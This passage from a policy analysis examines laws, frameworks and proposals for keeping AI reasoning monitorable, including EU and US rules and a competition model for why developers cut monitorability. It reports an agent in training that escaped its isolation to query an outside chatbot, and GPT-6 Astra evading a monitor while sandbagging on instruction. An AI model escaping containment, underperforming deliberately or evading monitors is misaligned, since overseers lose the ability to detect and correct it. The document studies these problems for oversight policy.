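The later commitments are an improvement, mainly because they make monitorability part of a decision that can reject a model. But a standard can bind the company only if someone can tell when a model has failed it. A public numerical threshold would work best. OpenAI could also give a confidential threshold to an outside auditor, which would keep the company from changing it after seeing the results.

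### Where the loss matters most

An incident soon after the release showed how much OpenAI depends on internal monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alarm 3 minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause such activity if they couldn't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes.

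OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has also built a central control system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but most of the delay in September came before anyone gave the order. Clear reasoning text could shorten that delay, because a reviewer who can read what an agent was trying to do needs less time to decide whether an alarm is real.

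According to the November document, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it can't yet count on a model to behave well. For public release, it relies more on the model's own good behaviour. OpenAI's case for releasing Astra was mostly about public release, and it is fairly convincing there for ordinary failures. But the fall in monitorability also affects Astra, and probably its successors, during training, when OpenAI can't yet appeal to good behaviour to make up for it.

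## What does the law require, and who should set the limit?

OpenAI could promise a limit without naming a number because no major law requires one. European and Californian rules either use words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" or leave the standard to the developer. American credit law is stricter, and in principle bars lenders from giving any inaccurate reasons for their decisions.

| Duty | In force in December 2026? | Permitted inaccuracy or loss | Would a cheaper version trigger a new assessment? |
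|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13–15 | No, they start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No number ("sufficiently transparent") | Yes, if the change is unplanned and affects compliance |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | On paper, since August 2026 | No number ("clear and meaningful") | No |
| EU data protection law | Yes | No number, but the explanation must describe the method actually used | Perhaps, if the risk to people changes |
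| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for companies that signed it | The developer decides | Yes, if the change undermines the developer's case for accepting the risk |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The developer decides | A new report, if the developer considers the model substantially modified |
| US credit rules | Yes | None, apart from inadvertent errors | No |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's main duties on explanation and oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as credit scoring and many medical devices. The amended text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes staying aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Article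 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must declare in the instructions.

The declared accuracy figure describes the system's answers, so a provider could truthfully declare that its credit model is right 95 percent of the time without ever measuring how often the model's stated reasons are true. A regulator could object under Articles 13 and 14, but would have no threshold to cite.

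These articles don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Even then, the duties probably wouldn't apply to the payments agent, because Annex III doesn't list ordinary payments.

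Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this trigger as a substantial modification, and a recital in the original Act supports that reading. Under the exemption, a lender that switches to a cheaper, less faithful model in November 2027 could keep it for years without meeting Articles 13 to 15, but a lender that buys the same model as a new product in January 2028 would have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

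### When does a cheaper version need a new assessment?

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the rules. A later change is a substantial modification if the assessment didn't foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment.

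*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, proposes that regulators look for significant effects on properties such as bias, robustness and interpretability. It lists distillation and changes of architecture among the technical changes that may alter a system's risk. Quantization isn't listed, so it would have to qualify through its effects on those properties.

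Those effects are hard to judge without a numerical limit. The drop in Qwen2.5-14B's biasing-features score from 90 to 42 percent under 4-bit GPTQ was surely significant. Whether a fall from 90 to 84 percent would affect compliance depends on how much transparency counts as "sufficient".

Providers can also avoid the question of substantial modification by planning ahead. If the first assessment covers 4-bit quantization, a later switch to it is no longer unforeseen. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to define that assessment. A good plan would resemble the FDA's change control plans, with named techniques, a test and a margin. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, and they could rule out vague plans that only mention "compression" as a possibility.

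If a hospital quantizes a vendor's model itself and the change is substantial, the hospital legally becomes the provider and has to carry out the new assessment.

Assessing AI systems one at a time can miss losses caused by their interaction. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses risk scores from one AI system to set the alarm thresholds of another. The first vendor releases a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The second system may then get worse at spotting patients in danger, although nobody has changed it and neither vendor has made a substantial modification. Similarly, a monitor tuned to one model's reasoning could get worse when the developer updates that model.

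### The right to a true reason

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person has a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision that relies on a high-risk system and significantly harms her interests. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of Annex III, so a refused borrower could use it but most patients could not.

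artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, which the Omnibus left alone. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk now apply only from December 2027. Until then, a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk, so nobody has the right yet.

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations of AI decisions must let people challenge those decisions effectively. A false reason can't do that. If a model rejects an applicant because of her postcode but she is told that her income was too low, she will send in payslips, which won't help.

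European borrowers already have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court read this phrase as including the reasons for a particular result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court held that a person can ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, which comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

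In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific, principal reasons, at least when the applicant asks. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and no provision allows a percentage of them to be false.

The regulation excuses inadvertent errors, which are mechanical, electronic or clerical mistakes that happen despite reasonable precautions. A lender would struggle, however, to call false reasons inadvertent if it switched models knowing from its tests that 5 percent of them were false. Quantizing the model requires no new approval, but every refusal letter sent afterwards must still give accurate reasons. The safest course is probably to use a scoring model simple enough for ordinary software to calculate the reasons directly.

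### Rules for frontier models

Developers of the most capable models have more freedom. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for them to comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it specify their own criteria for acceptable risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, whose *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) adds that their risk tiers should include safety margins. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to reduce it before going ahead. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning as one way to do this.

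A developer could therefore follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) with a model whose reasoning nobody can read, if its other safeguards were good enough. Under one of the Code's principles, however, appropriate measures must often be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A company that gives up monitoring its models' reasoning may not meet that standard if other companies monitor theirs well. Signatories must also update their safety report when something materially undermines their case for accepting a risk. Looping or heavy quantization could undermine that case, but the developer is the first to judge whether this has happened.

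OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Code and California's law. The framework has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. At Tier 3, monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control". Monitorability can therefore help determine a model's risk tier, but the framework gives no detection rate at which evasion becomes "reliable", and OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform and hide it, the model got past a monitor in most cases, but it's unclear whether that would be enough for Tier 2.

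Under the framework, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is a useful example of a safety margin, and the same caution would suit losses of monitorability.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Each developer defines "substantially modified" in its own framework, so a company could decide that quantization never counts.

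SB 53 also penalises developers that don't follow their own frameworks, by up to $1 million per violation. That makes published commitments more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague. A company whose framework promised a detection rate of at least 90 percent could be fined for releasing a model with a rate of 88 percent, but it would be much less likely to be fined if it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring.

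Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A regulator with those powers could test monitorability even if the law did not mention it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they would be more likely to see the models' raw reasoning.

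### Why each company would cut first

A developer that values monitorability may still give it up because its competitors might. Suppose two companies sell payments agents, and each makes a profit of $10 million a month. Making an agent's reasoning less readable saves its developer $1 million a month in computing but adds $2 million in expected costs from incidents, a net loss of $1 million. But if only one company does it, that company can also lower its prices and take $3 million of profit from the other.

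| Monthly profit (company A, company B) | B keeps readable reasoning | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps readable reasoning** | $10m, $10m | $7m, $12m |
| **A cuts it** | $12m, $7m | $9m, $9m |

Each company earns $2 million more by cutting, whatever the other does, so both cut and end up with $9 million instead of $10 million. The table leaves out any harm the companies don't pay for, so their customers may be worse off too.

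A regulator could stop this with a penalty of more than $2 million a month for cutting monitorability. Customers could also stop it if they cared enough about monitorability that a company could take less than $1 million from its rival by cutting it. Neither company would then want to cut it.

The companies might also restrain each other if each can see what the other is doing. A company that cuts first gains $2 million a month until its rival follows, then loses $1 million a month compared with the original arrangement. If the rival notices after a month, the first company loses its gain within two more months. If the rival takes a year to notice, the first company stays ahead for another two years. Prompt disclosure could therefore prevent some cuts even without a penalty.

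The problem gets worse as the saving grows. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Delaney, Guest and Araujo argue that the choice between voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements depends on the "monitorability tax", which here means the developer's overall cost of preserving monitorability compared with the benefit to society. The part of the tax that comes from forgoing looping seems modest, since *SMELT* found training savings of 6.8 to 18 percent. A voluntary agreement might hold at that level, but would probably collapse if reasoning without text became ten times cheaper.

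### Who should set the limit?

Developers know their models best and can revise a limit within days. But they are also the players in the game described above, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, concedes that frontier companies "largely set their own rules". A company can at least divide the job internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities signatories must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the payments company, for example, the manager whose budget gains $60,000 a month from the cheaper agent shouldn't also certify that its monitor still works.

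Standards bodies are better at defining tests than at deciding how much harm is tolerable. They could settle which cases count, how to calculate a detection rate and how to count the steps in opaque serial depth. But they are slow, and one that needs three years to agree on a test could easily finish after developers have changed how their models reason. Orrick lists technical standards as a major challenge in applying the AI Act and one reason for the delay.

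Regulators can impose a limit on every competitor at once, which removes the advantage of being the first to reduce faithfulness or monitorability. They can also see confidential information that companies would never show each other. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and clarified its powers to inspect them. The main objection is that regulators have very little data on which to base a limit.

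Courts usually act after somebody has been hurt, and they see one case at a time. They are good at deciding whether a lender gave a false reason or a developer broke its promise, but much less suited to choosing between a 3-point margin and a 5-point one.

Customers can set limits by contract. The payments company could demand a minimum detection rate, notice before each model update and the right to stay on the old version while it runs its own tests. This works well for harms to the customer, if the customer is big enough to negotiate, but less well for harms to other people. A borrower who is refused a loan, for example, has no say in the contract between her bank and its AI supplier.

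These strengths suggest a division of labour. A standards body or another independent organisation would define the test, and a regulator would set the minimum wherever outsiders bear most of the harm. Businesses could settle the rest by contract.

### Disclosure and outside checks

Most current proposals ask developers to disclose more rather than set a numerical limit. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) has three parts.

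Companies would publish a policy on which architectures they think could harm monitorability, what evidence would show that a particular design doesn't, and how they trade performance against monitorability. They would also report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, and outsiders would check these figures. About every six months, companies would show independent experts their unredacted evidence on monitorability and let them run their own experiments. A new design that greatly increased depth could trigger an extra review.

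The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as released models, if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Redwood notes that a company can abandon a bad design more easily early in its research. The outsiders wouldn't necessarily have to see the secret design, since interviewing employees might be enough if employees could also report false statements directly to the outsiders.

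This trigger would cover looping, which EU law might not cover if the developer had planned for it. It wouldn't cover quantization, because rounding a model's weights doesn't lengthen its chain of computation. Redwood's proposal would also let the company decide the trade-off, though outsiders could then criticise the decision and check whether the company kept to it.

Davies and Bearman want developers to report their five indicators every quarter or with every release. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and found that all three fully disclosed uplift, the benefit of reading the reasoning as well as the actions, but only partly disclosed the other four indicators. The companies define and measure the indicators differently, so a customer can't easily use the results to choose between them.

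Disclosure may not be enough. OpenAI reported Astra's loss of monitorability, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure may be too weak. They describe a stricter proposal by the Google DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, which would require developers that move away from written reasoning to demonstrate that monitorability hasn't declined. Developers should bear that burden of proof, but the requirement would still need a margin, because no finite test can prove that a loss is exactly zero.

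OpenAI has itself asked for binding rules. Six days after Astra's release, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should have to monitor for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that their safeguards work. He called for an industry standard on monitoring as a first step, with mandatory federal rules alongside it. He also announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, including SB 813 on independent safety assessors and AB 1405 on AI auditors, but he didn't propose a minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI has a commercial reason to want binding rules as well as a safety reason, because rules that apply to every developer would protect it from being undercut.

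Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that would be useful whatever the size of the monitorability tax. Developers would publish monitorability results, governments would prepare to verify them, and researchers would look for ways to monitor models that don't reason in text. But one co-author later sounded less sure in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, where he guessed that chains of thought were still worth preserving but thought the risk of the policy backfiring seemed real. He wanted researchers to find out how much developers would save by abandoning readable reasoning.

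### The case against a fixed number

One danger of requiring a minimum score is that developers will train for it. If a regulator required a legibility grade of at least 3 out of 4, the easiest way to comply might be to reward a model for tidy reasoning, and scores would rise while monitors caught less. The Frontier Model Forum advises against such rewards, all else equal, because the text may stop matching what the model does.

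Davies and Bearman try to prevent this by specifying what developers should report without prescribing a test. They also use several indicators, since a model trained to do well on one may do noticeably badly on another. Leaving the choice of test open is sensible for disclosure, but a limit needs an agreed test, or each developer will choose one that it passes. A regulator could make gaming harder by keeping the test cases secret, replacing them often and rerunning the baseline model on each new set. It could also set the limit on detection instead of legibility, since making the text easier to read doesn't by itself help a monitor catch a forged invoice.

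The measures are also immature. In a discussion of *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, one of its authors argued that existing metrics could give a good score to a model that hides its reasoning in a code. They would also give a bad score to a model that invents reasons for its answers, even if that model could not cause a catastrophe without first writing out a plan that a monitor could read.

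This is a good argument against one universal score, but a weaker one against a limit for a specific use, such as the minimum share of forged invoices that a payments monitor must catch. Waiting for better metrics also leaves developers to choose the level of monitorability with each release. A regulator could instead set a provisional limit and a date for reviewing it.

The most serious objection to a numerical limit is that it could lock in one technique. A law that required readable chains of thought might force developers to keep them even after someone finds a better way to inspect a model's internal activity. CERRE similarly warns that numerical thresholds in EU guidance shouldn't favour a particular technology.

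*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* discusses a proposal that would avoid this by letting developers pass a safety gate with any monitoring method that works. (Neuralese is reasoning in a model's internal states instead of words.) If a new architecture made a model fail the gate, the developer could undo the change or find another way to monitor the model. The rule might require the payments company's safeguards together to catch 95 percent of harmful transfers in cases chosen by an outside tester. The company could meet it by reading the agent's reasoning, inspecting its internal activity or watching its actions. But it couldn't rely on a new method until that method had passed the same test as the old one.
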